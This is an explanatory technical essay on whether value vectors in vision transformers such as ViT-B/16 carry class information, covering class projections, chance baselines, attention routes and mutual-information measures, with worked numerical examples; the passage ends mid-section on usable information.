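# Class information in the value vectors of vision transformers, and whether optimised images can show it

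## What a value vector is, and three meanings of "contains class information"

A vision transformer is a neural network that sorts images into classes. It cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and repeatedly adds other vectors to these until it can predict the class from one of them. Many of the vectors it adds are value vectors, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every image. The network varies only how much of each it adds. A value vector has the same length as the vectors the network uses to score classes, so anyone with the weights can compare the two. Some value vectors point strongly towards one class or a few related ones.

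Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) made this comparison for seven vision transformers in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They did not establish what activates the vectors. Their study also raises the questions of how much information a value vector that points to a class contains about that class, and whether one can compute an image that shows this information. Both answers depend on what "contains" means, which depends on how the network is built.

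### The network, with ViT-B/16 as the example

The transformer comes from machine translation and language modelling. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. One of the paper's models is ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "Base" size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. The model cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, which makes 768 numbers, and a learned matrix turns these into a vector that also happens to have 768 numbers. The network then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The results are the 196 image tokens. The network puts one more token in front of them, called [CLS] (short for "class"), which starts from the same learned state for every image.

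These 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks. Every block has a self-attention layer, in which tokens take in information from one another, and then an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which treats each token on its own. Neither layer overwrites a token's state. Each computes an update, and the network adds the update to the state:

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

LN is layer normalisation, which brings a token's 768 numbers to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. The running state x is the residual stream. The layers change x only by adding to it, so it makes sense to ask what a single term in the sum contributes.

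After block 12, the network normalises the [CLS] token once more and multiplies it by a matrix E, which has one row for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection. Vilas and colleagues call each row a class prototype. The score of class c is the dot product of its prototype e_c with the normalised [CLS] token, plus a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Each class has exactly one prototype only if the classifier is a single linear layer. The fine-tuned models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues have such a classifier, but during earlier training on a larger collection, the classifier also has a hidden layer. Some other vision transformers have no [CLS] token and classify from the average of the image tokens.

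Fine-tuning usually uses images of 384 by 384 pixels, which gives 576 image tokens instead of 196. Each layer applies the same weights to every token, so the weights do not depend on the number of tokens.

### Keys and values in the MLP layers

Leaving out the constant terms, an MLP layer computes

MLP(X) = GELU(X·W_in)·W_out

where X has one row per token. In ViT-B/16 the matrix W_in has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, and W_out has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. GELU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly as they are and brings negative ones close to zero.

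The formula is easier to interpret one hidden neuron at a time. Take the normalised state x of one token and neuron number j. The layer forms the dot product of x with column j of W_in, adds a constant, and applies GELU. The result is a single number, m_j. It then multiplies row j of W_out by m_j. It does this for all 3,072 neurons and adds everything up:

MLP(x) = m_1·v_1 + m_2·v_2 + … + m_3072·v_3072 + b, with m_j = GELU(x·k_j + a_j)

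The column k_j is the key vector, the row v_j is the value vector, and m_j is the memory coefficient. (Some papers transpose the matrices, which swaps rows and columns.) Writing the layer this way doesn't change what it computes, but it separates what depends on the image from what does not. A value vector is a fixed set of 768 weights, and only its coefficient changes between images and tokens.

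The 12 MLP layers of ViT-B/16 have 36,864 value vectors in total, which contain about 28 million numbers, a third of the model's 86 million parameters. A 224 × 224 pixel image produces about 7.3 million coefficients, one for each pairing of a value vector with a token. The final term b does not belong to any neuron, and the layer adds it to every token of every image.

The words "key" and "value" come from work on memory in neural networks. A key-value memory compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well each key matches. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared the formula for this memory with the formula for the MLP layer, which is called the feed-forward layer in language models. The only difference they found is that the memory normalises its weights with a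 softmax, so that they sum to one, while the transformer layer does not. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the similarity in 2017. Geva and colleagues' contribution was to examine the memories in a trained model.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 10 randomly chosen keys from each layer of a 16-layer language model. For each key, the researchers searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that gave the highest coefficients, and asked graduate students to find what these had in common. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word. Keys in the higher layers more often responded to topics, and one in the last layer responded to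 passages about television shows. A single key commonly responds to several patterns, and when these are unrelated, the neuron is called polysemantic.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) gives the arithmetic for value vectors that later work on images adopted. Each neuron contributes to an output's score the dot product of the output's embedding e with m_j·v_j, which equals m_j times (e·v_j). The factor e·v_j is a static score that can be computed without any input, while m_j is dynamic, meaning it depends on the input, and is the same for all outputs. A positive product raises the output's score and a negative one lowers it. GPT-2, one of the models in that paper, has the same dimensions as ViT-B/16: 12 layers, width 768, and 3,072 neurons per layer.

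This reading is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same decomposition and compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large set. One detail differs in vision transformers. The 2020 language model used an activation function that never gives a negative coefficient, but GELU can go as low as about −0.17, so a neuron that is "off" in a vision transformer may subtract a little of its value vector.

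### The other "value" in the attention layers

The terms "key" and "value" were used for attention long before anyone applied them to MLP layers, and they mean something different there. Each of the 12 attention heads in a ViT-B/16 layer computes three short vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. For each token, the head then averages the values of all the tokens, weighted by how well their keys match that token's query. This kind of value is an activation, X·W_V, with 64 numbers per token in each head. It changes with the image, so it cannot be a fixed piece of class information.

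Vilas and colleagues use the term for something else. After the heads have done their averaging, the layer strings their outputs together into 12 × 64 = 768 numbers and multiplies these by an output matrix with 768 rows. Those rows are weights, they have the length of the residual stream, and the layer adds them to it in varying amounts. They are the attention layer's value vectors. The matching keys are the columns of W_V, the very matrix that yields the "values" of the usual account. For token i the coefficient of value vector j is

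m_ij = Σ_t A_it · (x_t·k_j)

where A_it is the attention that token i pays to token t. So the coefficient can be high because of a pattern somewhere else in the image, provided that token i attends to the place. From here on "value vector" always means a row of an output matrix, in either kind of layer.

Single value vectors are less trustworthy in attention layers than in MLP layers, because an attention head applies no function like GELU between W_V and the output matrix. If one rotates the 64 columns of W_V that belong to a head and rotates the 64 matching rows of the output matrix back, the network gives exactly the same answer to every image but has different value vectors. The network's function therefore determines the space that a head's 64 rows span, but not the individual rows. In an MLP layer, GELU acts on each neuron separately, so a general rotation would change the output. The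 signs of the coefficients also differ between the two layer types. An attention coefficient can be negative as easily as positive, and when it is negative, the value vector pushes down the classes it points to.

### Three readings of "contains class information"

The claim that a neuron's value vector in ViT-B/16 contains information about the class "tennis ball" may be about geometry, statistics or causation. Each meaning requires a different test.

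The geometric reading of "contains class information" concerns which classes the value vector promotes. The class projection multiplies v_j by the class matrix to give 1,000 static scores, and the highest scores identify those classes. The projection needs no images. This is the only one of the three readings that concerns the value vector by itself.

This projection is an approximation. The plain product E·v_j leaves out the final normalisation between the residual stream and the class matrix, though Geva and colleagues checked in 2022 that their findings for language models hold when it is included. The projection also assumes that early layers write in the same coordinates that the last layer reads, an assumption Geva and colleagues had called naive in their 2020 paper. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a post from early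 2024, Joseph applied the final classifier to the tokens of earlier layers. A reader commented on how badly this worked in the earliest layers, and the reply acknowledged that the layers may not share a basis and that such readings may mislead.

People also readily see themes in lists. Annotators in 2022 looked at lists of the 30 words that a GPT-2 value vector promotes most, and assigned 37% of the words to some concept. They still assigned 16% when the lists came from random vectors with the same mean and spread. So a list of top classes that seems coherent is weak evidence until someone compares it with lists from random vectors.

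The statistical reading concerns how well an observer could guess an image's class from the coefficient m_j alone. Measuring this requires a set of labelled images, and the result depends on that set. It also requires a rule for turning each image's 197 coefficients into one number, such as taking the largest or the one at the [CLS] token.

A natural measure is mutual information, the average number of bits by which the coefficient reduces uncertainty about the label. With 1,000 equally common classes, the maximum is about 10 bits. This average can be low even for a neuron that identifies one class perfectly. A neuron that is on for every tennis ball and nothing else carries only about 0.011 bits, because for 999 images in 1,000 it only rules out one class. Measures that take one class at a time avoid this problem.

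The statistical reading does not involve the value vector. The layer computes the coefficient m_j before it uses v_j, so an observer would learn just as much from m_j if v_j were replaced with random numbers.

Under the causal reading, a value vector contains class information to the extent that removing its neuron changes the prediction. To test this, one sets m_j to zero, or to its average over many images, runs the rest of the network, and compares the class scores with the original ones. The result depends on the rest of the model. Removing the neuron may have little effect because other neurons push the same class, and later layers may transform what v_j wrote. In the language model of 2020, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value vector in it. When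 so many vectors combine in this way, one vector's top output is a poor guide to what removing it would do.

In a model that classifies from [CLS], image tokens can influence the prediction only through a later attention layer. No attention layer follows the MLP layer of block 12, the last block, so whatever that MLP layer adds to an image token has no effect on the prediction, even if the value vector aligns closely with a class. Vilas and colleagues give this as the reason why block 11 has the last MLP layer whose additions to the image tokens can still reach [CLS].

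An invented neuron can illustrate the disagreement. It is in the MLP layer of block 12 and acts on the [CLS] token, so its effect on the scores is direct if we ignore the final normalisation. Its value vector points to ball games, most strongly to tennis. This is plausible because a real value vector in a sister model, ViT-B/32, has racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball as its top classes. The invented neuron's key responds to mown grass. In a test with 50 images from each of the 1,000 classes, the neuron is clearly active for 60 of the classes.

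| Class | Static score of the value vector | Images with the neuron on (of 50) | Predictions that change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn mower | 0.0 | 45 | 0 |
| Croquet ball | 0.4 | 15 | 9 |

By its geometry, this is a tennis-ball neuron. When it is on, the best guess for the image's class is "lawn mower", which is right three times out of four. Removing it would hurt the classification of croquet balls. In one of those nine images, the neuron's coefficient is 3 and the final scores are 11.0 for croquet ball, 10.6 for golf ball and 6.0 for tennis ball. The neuron supplied 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 of the croquet ball's score, 0.3 of the golf ball's (whose static score is 0.1) and 2.7 of the tennis ball's. Without it the scores are 9.8, 10.3 and 3.3, and the network predicts "golf ball". The neuron added most to the tennis ball's score, but that score was too low to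 affect the prediction. Its smaller contribution to the croquet ball's score was enough to put that class ahead of golf ball. The neuron stays off for actual photographs of tennis balls, which in this invented set show clay or hard courts.

All three answers are correct because they answer different questions. The claim that such a neuron "encodes tennis balls" would be true according to one answer and false according to the other two.

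### What an image can reach

An optimised image is one computed to raise a chosen quantity inside the network, usually by adjusting pixels or the input of an image generator. Value vectors are weights, so an image does not change them and can only raise or lower the coefficient of neuron j.

To raise m_j, the optimiser changes the pixels of an image I along the gradient of m_j with respect to I. This gradient depends on the key k_j, the slope of GELU, and all the layers below that turn the pixels into the state x, but not on the value vector v_j. Two networks that differ only in v_j will therefore produce the same image from the same starting point, even if one value vector promotes tennis balls and the other arctic foxes. For the invented neuron, that image would show mown grass. A person who looked at it might well say "lawn", which would describe the key correctly, but they would have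 learnt nothing about what the value vector promotes.

A key in block 11 or 12 responds to a token's state after ten or more blocks have processed it, not directly to the image. A pattern in that state may correspond to a texture, an object, a whole scene, or several unrelated things. An optimised image therefore shows the combined effect of the key and all the layers before it.

How closely a key's pattern matches its value vector's preferred output therefore has to be measured. Training encourages some match, because a neuron that promotes "tennis ball" lowers the training error only if its key responds where promoting that class helps. But the key could also do this by responding to court lines, a racket or a player's white shoes. Geva and colleagues measured the match in language models in 2020. For each neuron, they found the piece of text that gave the highest coefficient and checked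 whether its next word was the one the value vector ranked first. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%. Among the 100 value vectors that most strongly favoured one word, 46 had at least one match in their top 50 pieces of text.

These rates do not carry over directly to images. The test requires an exact match among about 268,000 words, whereas an image classifier has 1,000 classes, so a random guess is right once in 1,000 tries. Geva and colleagues expected their observations to hold for other kinds of transformer but left this for others to verify. Their result does show that the link between a key and its value can be weak even in a network that works well, and that it grows stronger towards the output.

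Vilas and colleagues analysed the value vectors but left to future work what the keys encode in terms that people can understand, because vision transformers have no common vocabulary for interpreting both. Many language models do, because they use one matrix both to turn words into vectors at the input and to turn vectors into word scores at the output. A vision transformer's input matrix instead relates patches of pixels to states, and its output matrix relates states to classes.

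Class names can describe only some of what the middle layers of the network may be doing. Joseph calls ImageNet's 1,000 classes a makeshift dictionary and gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet has no class for the colour yellow, so describing a key that responds to it requires images, either photographs found to raise the key's coefficient or an image computed to raise it.

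## Evidence from the weights: which classes a value vector promotes

Vilas and colleagues compute the class projection of all the value vectors in a layer at once, as

P = E · W_outᵀ

after scaling every row of both matrices to length one. Each entry of P is then a cosine similarity. It is 1 if a class prototype and a value vector point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For an MLP layer of ViT-B/16, P has 1,000 rows, one per class, and 3,072 columns, one per value vector.

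The largest entry in a class's row is its class-value agreement score. It measures how closely the best-matching value vector in the layer aligns with that class.

An example with three dimensions instead of 768 shows the arithmetic. The classes are tabby cat, collie and banana, and the layer has two value vectors, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u = (0, 0.6, 0.8). All the vectors already have length one.

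| Class | Prototype | Similarity to v | Added by v at coefficient 2 | Similarity to u | Class-value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Collie | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 1.92 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Banana | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The similarity of v to the collie prototype is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so with a coefficient of 2 the vector adds 1.92 to the collie's score. If the three classes started with equal scores, and so a probability of one third each, the collie ends up with 61%, the tabby with 30% and the banana with 9%. The vector raised the tabby's score, but the tabby's probability fell slightly because the collie's score rose more. The prediction depends on how much a value vector adds to one class's score compared with the others.

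The tabby's agreement score of 0.60 also comes from v, which promotes the collie more strongly. A class can therefore score well in a layer where no value vector promotes it above all other classes.

Scaling the vectors to length one makes different models comparable, but it discards the lengths, which affect how much a neuron adds to a class score. That amount is the neuron's coefficient times the cosine similarity, times the lengths of the value vector and the prototype. With the same coefficient, a long value vector with a similarity of 0.3 can add more than a short one with a similarity of 0.9. To find the strongest contributions in language models, Geva and colleagues (2022) ranked them by the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector.

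### Results for seven models

Three of the seven models that Vilas and colleagues examined are standard ones: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16, which has 24 blocks. The other four are variants:

- a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes
- a model whose first training used a version of ImageNet-21k with better labels
- a model with an added module that aligns the states of all tokens with the classes
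- a model that classifies from the average of the image tokens instead of [CLS]

Vilas and colleagues used a model with random weights as a baseline. In the deeper blocks, the agreement scores of both MLP and attention layers were significantly higher than the baseline, and the peaks were higher in MLP layers than in attention layers. The researchers conclude that MLP layers change the class scores more strongly.

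The average-pooled model did not follow this pattern. The researchers suggest that it may spread its class information over many value vectors. Its accuracy on their images was still 84.1%, compared with 85.7% for ViT-B/16, so a model can evidently classify well without strong matches between individual value vectors and classes. A low agreement score therefore does not show that a layer lacks class information.

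The appendix lists the top classes of 14 value vectors from MLP layer 11, seven each from ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. These are some of them:

| Model | Value vector | Classes it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
| ViT-B/32 | 10 | agama, whiptail, alligator, green lizard, American chameleon |
| ViT-B/32 | 33 | strawberry, pineapple, tray, banana |
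| ViT-B/32 | 35 | rifle, revolver, assault rifle, scabbard, holster |
| ViT-B/16 | 24 | rifle, assault rifle, revolver, bow, holster |
| ViT-B/16 | 26 | drum, maraca, bell, steel drum, drumstick |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
| ViT-B/16 | 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

Most of these vectors promote a group of related classes. Value vector 40 promotes three kinds of spider, the spider-like harvestman and the spider's web. It could help the network tell a spider from a lizard, but the list gives little reason to think it separates a barn spider from a garden spider. Some groups seem to follow the setting of a photograph more than the kind of object. For example, a water buffalo and a gondola have little in common except that photographs often show both in water. There is no obvious reason for the catamaran to be grouped with rodents.

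Vilas and colleagues found these examples by manual inspection and do not say how many of the layer's 3,072 vectors are similar. The highest index among the listed vectors is 40 in one model and 26 in the other, so the researchers may have inspected the vectors in order from the start of the layer and kept the clearest cases. If they did, such vectors are common, perhaps one in six or one in four.

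A more serious difficulty is that related classes have similar prototypes. In the three-dimensional example, tabby and collie have a similarity of 0.8, so any vector with a similarity of 0.96 to collie must have a similarity of at least 0.60 to tabby. The constraint is looser at lower similarities, but a random direction with similarity s to the collie prototype still has, on average, a similarity of 0.8 × s to the tabby prototype. If the spider classes have similar prototypes, even a random vector with one spider among its top classes will often have others. The coherence of a list may therefore come partly from the class matrix.

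The random-weight baseline does not settle this if it also replaces the class matrix with random numbers, because related classes then no longer have similar prototypes. A better control keeps the trained class matrix and projects random vectors through it, as Geva and colleagues did with the output matrices of language models. The gap they found in GPT-2 is wider for concepts based on meaning alone. Annotators assigned 24.9% of the top words to such a concept for real value vectors and 4% for random vectors. In a second, 16-layer model, annotators found some pattern in 55.1% of the words for real vectors and 22.7% for random ones, and all the patterns in the random lists were groups of names. The vision transformer examples have no such comparison.

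### How high a score chance alone gives

If a layer's value vectors pointed in random directions, unrelated to the classes, the similarity between a value vector and a fixed prototype in 768 dimensions would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The agreement score is the highest of many such similarities, so its average would be above zero even for random vectors.

The largest of 3,072 random draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected agreement score in an MLP layer, which has 3,072 value vectors, is about 0.13. An attention layer has only 768, so the largest draw lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the expected score is about 0.11. These figures are calculated from the layer sizes, not measured in a model.

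The chance level is about 0.015 higher for MLP layers than for attention layers because MLP layers have four times as many value vectors. The random-weight baseline has the same sizes as the trained model, so comparing the two within one type of layer is fair. Comparing an MLP peak with an attention peak is fair only after subtracting each layer's chance level.

The appendix lists need a different chance baseline, because each list starts from a value vector and searches through the classes. With 1,000 independent prototypes, a random value vector would have a similarity of about 0.12 to its top class, so a similarity of 0.12 is not evidence that a vector promotes that class. Among all 3 million pairs of value vector and class in an MLP layer, the best match by chance would be about 0.18, so a similarity well above 0.2 is very unlikely to come from random directions.

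However, trained vectors are not spread evenly over all directions, which can raise the scores even when a value vector doesn't favour any class over the others. Suppose that every prototype had a similarity of 0.3 to some common direction and one value vector pointed exactly that way. All 1,000 classes would then have an agreement score of at least 0.3, far above chance. But if the prototypes had equal lengths, this value vector would add the same amount to every class score and wouldn't change any probability. Subtracting the average prototype from each row of E before scaling avoids this problem. It doesn't change the network's predictions, because they depend only on differences between class scores. The published score does not include this step.

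### Normalisation and negative values

With the final layer normalisation, which the class projection leaves out, a neuron that adds m·v to the [CLS] token contributes to class c

(m/σ) · Σ_k e_ck · γ_k · (v_k − v̄)

where k runs over the 768 coordinates, v̄ is the average of the value vector's own coordinates, γ_k is a learned scale for each coordinate, and σ is the spread of the complete [CLS] state. The spread depends on the image, but it divides the contributions to all classes equally and cannot change their order.

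The learned scales can change the order of the classes. If γ is (2, 0.25, 1) in the example and we ignore the subtraction of the average, the value vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) acts like (1.2, 0.2, 0). Per unit of coefficient, it adds 1.20 to the tabby's score and 1.08 to the collie's, so it now favours the tabby. Everything in the formula except m and σ is a weight, so including the scales takes one extra multiplication and no images.

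The agreement score also ignores the negative end of the projection. A value vector with a similarity of −0.9 to the banana prototype strongly lowers the model's score for banana whenever its coefficient is positive, but the agreement score counts only the largest positive similarities. Such suppression may matter, since Geva and colleagues found it in a language model. They studied 1,579 cases in which an MLP layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 moved the model's eventual prediction into first place. Among the ten strongest contributions in each layer, they report a maximum of 8.5 for the score given to that word, a minimum of −4.9 and a mean of 1.3. The layers mainly promoted the winning word, but some strong contributions lowered its score.

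In attention layers, the coefficient can be negative as easily as positive, and when it is negative, a value vector that points away from "banana" promotes that class. A fair score for these layers would therefore use the absolute value of the similarity. Ignoring the sign doubles the number of directions that can match a class, which raises the score expected by chance from 0.11 to about 0.12.

Even this version depends on the individual rows of an attention head's output matrix, which can be rotated without changing what the network does. The length of a class prototype's projection onto the space spanned by a head's 64 rows does not change under this rotation, so it is a better measure. For a random space of this size, the expected length is about √(64/768) = 0.29. A head that specialises in writing class information should exceed this for many classes. The measure is useless for a whole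 attention layer, because the layer's 768 rows normally span the entire residual stream.

### The route from an image token to [CLS]

The direct projection E·v gives a value vector's effect on the class scores if the layer adds the vector to [CLS]. The output that the MLP layer of block 11 adds to the image tokens must pass through the attention layer of block 12 before it can affect the class scores.

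That layer changes what it carries. Leaving out normalisation, head number h of block 12 passes on to [CLS]

Σ_t a_t · m_t · (W_h · v)

where m_t is the neuron's coefficient at image token t, a_t is the attention that [CLS] pays to this token, and W_h is the head's combined value and output matrix. The vector that arrives is W_h·v, so its class projection is E·W_h·v. A head also transmits only 64 dimensions of the 768, and any part of v outside them is lost on this route.

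A head can completely change which class a value vector promotes. Suppose that a head in the three-dimensional example moves the second coordinate to the third and discards the original first and third coordinates. The value vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) then arrives at [CLS] as (0, 0, 0.8). Under direct projection the vector promotes "collie", but after passing through the head it pushes [CLS] towards "banana". Real heads may leave class directions mostly unchanged, but this has to be checked for each head.

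The average-pooled model does not have this problem. It classifies from the average of all the image tokens, so even the last MLP layer can change the class scores directly. Yet Vilas and colleagues did not find the pattern of strong alignment in this model.

Later studies that project internal states onto the classes have often used only [CLS]. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) does so for ViT-L/16 because training connects only the final state of [CLS] to the class matrix. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the classifier to the [CLS] state after each layer. Using only [CLS] avoids applying the class matrix to tokens it was not trained on, but it leaves out most of an MLP layer's output, which goes to the other tokens.

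Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, follow the longer route. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. It classifies an image by encoding phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. The phrase vectors take the place of class prototypes. In CLIP, the direct contribution of MLP layers to the output is almost the same for every image, so the direct projection would explain very little.

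For each neuron, the researchers add up everything that later attention heads carry from it to the output:

effect(I) = Σ_h Σ_i (m_i · a_hi) · (Q · W_h · v)

Here i runs over all tokens, h runs over the heads in all later layers, and Q is CLIP's final projection into the space it shares with text. The first bracket depends on the image I, while the second consists only of weights and gives a separate direction for every later head. They call the sum the second-order effect and include the normalisation terms when computing it.

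A single output direction per neuron was a good approximation, although the direction could in principle vary greatly between images, depending on which heads attend to the neuron's tokens. In layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model, the best single direction explained only 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effect, but the model's accuracy on ImageNet hardly fell when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects with their one-direction approximations. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images.

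They tested how much of the output takes this route by replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages over about 5,000 images. Accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations themselves and ran the rest of the network, it fell only to 52.3%, and a single direction explained 11.0% of the variance in the resulting changes. They attribute the smaller loss to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for missing input. The 29.6% measures how much the route normally carries, because the contribution is subtracted at the output, where no later layer can compensate. The 52.3% is closer to the accuracy the network would have without these neurons.

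Gandelsman and colleagues then expressed each neuron's direction as a sum of text vectors. With 128 texts per neuron, the model came close to its original accuracy. Many neurons combined unrelated things. For example, the strongest descriptions for neuron 2914 included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a bullmastiff's neck folds, and its strongest single words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet".

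The researchers used the accidental combinations to mislead the model, as a check on these descriptions. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they found words that deer-promoting neurons also promote, then had an image generator draw dogs with the things those words name. CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for an average of 22.7 out of 100 such images, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, between 5.3 and 8.0 images in 100 misled CLIP. These rates are low, but all were higher than the rates for random neurons, so the directions do contain information about what changes the model's output.

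The method still omits a neuron's effects on where later heads attend and on the activations of other neurons. The numbers also come from CLIP models, and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels may rely more on direct contributions. For block 11 of ViT-B/16, the corresponding calculation would be small because the only later heads are the 12 in block 12. It would involve computing E·W_h·v for each head and checking whether a vector that directly promotes spiders still does so after passing through that head.

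### What the same method finds in language models

Language models predict the next word at every position, so each token's residual stream leads directly to the output matrix, without the same gap. The vocabulary projection, the counterpart of the class projection, is now a common tool. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists value vectors among its uses and notes that single neurons often promote related words such as "press", "news" and "media".

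Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how much such a projection reveals about a neuron. They applied the final normalisation to each vector, projected it onto the vocabulary, and had a language model write a description from the highest- and lowest-scoring words. For comparison, they also used descriptions based on the texts that activate the neuron most. To test a description against inputs, they generated sentences that should activate the neuron and sentences that should not, and checked which activated it more. Across 2,560 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from the projection passed 71.2% of the time and those from activating texts 85.6%, compared with about half the time for guessing.

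In the output test, a feature's activation was artificially increased, and a judge model had to pick the resulting text from three sets using the feature's description. For sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream of Gemma-2, the judge chose correctly in 56.5% of cases with descriptions from the projection and in 49.2% with descriptions from activating texts, where guessing gives 33%. The projection did worse in early layers than in later ones. So it is a better guide to what a component does to the output than to what activates it, as one would expect from a method that uses only the output side.

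The output side can still give clues about the input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 sparse autoencoder features that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar, and in 13% they had no clear relation. In the rest, one was broader than the other or each described a different side of the feature. For features that no text in a large collection had activated, they built prompts from the words each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of these features in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers.

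A vector that mixes several concepts is a harder problem. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for neurons with a single concept by measuring the kurtosis of the projection, which is high when a few outputs have extreme scores and the rest lie close together. The median kurtosis of value vectors that earlier work had linked to single concepts was higher than the kurtosis of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one language model and 95% in another.

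The kurtosis of a value vector's class scores could supplement the class-value agreement score, because it shows how selective the vector is. It is unaffected by anything the vector adds equally to all classes. For an idealised vector that promotes some of 1,000 classes equally and has no effect on the rest, the kurtosis is about 998 for one class, 198 for five classes and 8 for a hundred. Scores drawn from a normal distribution would have a kurtosis of 3.

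Most neurons do not have such clean projections. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore search for nearby directions with higher kurtosis, hide the words that each direction accounts for, and search again. They then test whether text matching the description of a direction activates the neuron. Between 46% and 71% of the directions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. Taking the top words of the projection, hiding them, and taking the next ones did no better than chance on the model they tested. The top of a list may therefore leave out other things that the vector promotes. For example, if a value vector in a vision transformer promotes spiders most and musical instruments somewhat less, a list of its top five classes would make it look as if it promotes only spiders.

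## Evidence from recordings on natural images: what the activation tells about the class

The class projection shows what a neuron adds to the class scores when it is active. Finding out when it is active requires running the network on labelled photographs and recording the memory coefficients. These recordings provide evidence about whether the neuron "contains class information" in the statistical sense, which mutual information measures in bits.

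### Bits per image and bits per firing

Let Y be the class of an image and M a neuron's coefficient, reduced to one number per image. Before anyone looks at M, the uncertainty about the class is the entropy

H(Y) = −Σ_c p(c) · log₂ p(c)

For 1,000 equally likely classes this is log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. Once the observer knows that M = m, each probability p(c) changes to p(c | m), and the entropy changes to H(Y | m). The mutual information is the average reduction:

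I(M; Y) = H(Y) − Σ_m p(m) · H(Y | m)

Suppose a neuron fires on every image from five spider classes and on no other image. When it fires, five equally likely classes remain, which leaves log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so the observer has gained 7.64 bits. This happens for one image in 200. For the other 199 the neuron is silent, 995 classes remain, and the gain is only 0.0072 bits. The average is

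0.005 × 7.64 + 0.995 × 0.0072 = 0.045 bits

The average is low because the neuron is silent for nearly every image. The 7.64 bits are more relevant to value vectors because the layer adds a substantial amount of the vector only when the neuron fires.

Several neurons together can give less information about the class than the sum of their individual figures. With 200 such neurons, one for each group of five classes, the individual figures sum to 9.1 bits, but together the neurons only identify the group, which gives 7.64 bits. Their information overlaps because an observer who sees one fire already knows that the others are silent.

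Small samples also inflate the estimate. A neuron that fires at random on one image in 200 has no mutual information with the class, but by chance it will fire more often for some classes than others. Its estimated mutual information averages 0.011 bits with 50 images per class, a quarter of the spider neuron's figure, and 0.027 bits with five. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation shows how much of a result comes from this effect.

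### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information assumes an observer who can exploit any pattern, however complicated. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. An observer with unlimited computing power could decipher them, so they have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, even though nobody can read them in practice. Images raise the same problem. No calculation can increase the mutual information between an image and its label, so the raw pixels hold at least as much as any layer of a vision transformer, and the measure would show no gain from the network's processing.

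Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear classifiers. Each predictor assigns a probability to the correct class, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of that probability. H_V(Y | M) is the lowest loss that any predictor in V reaches when it sees M, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without M. The usable information is

I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | M)

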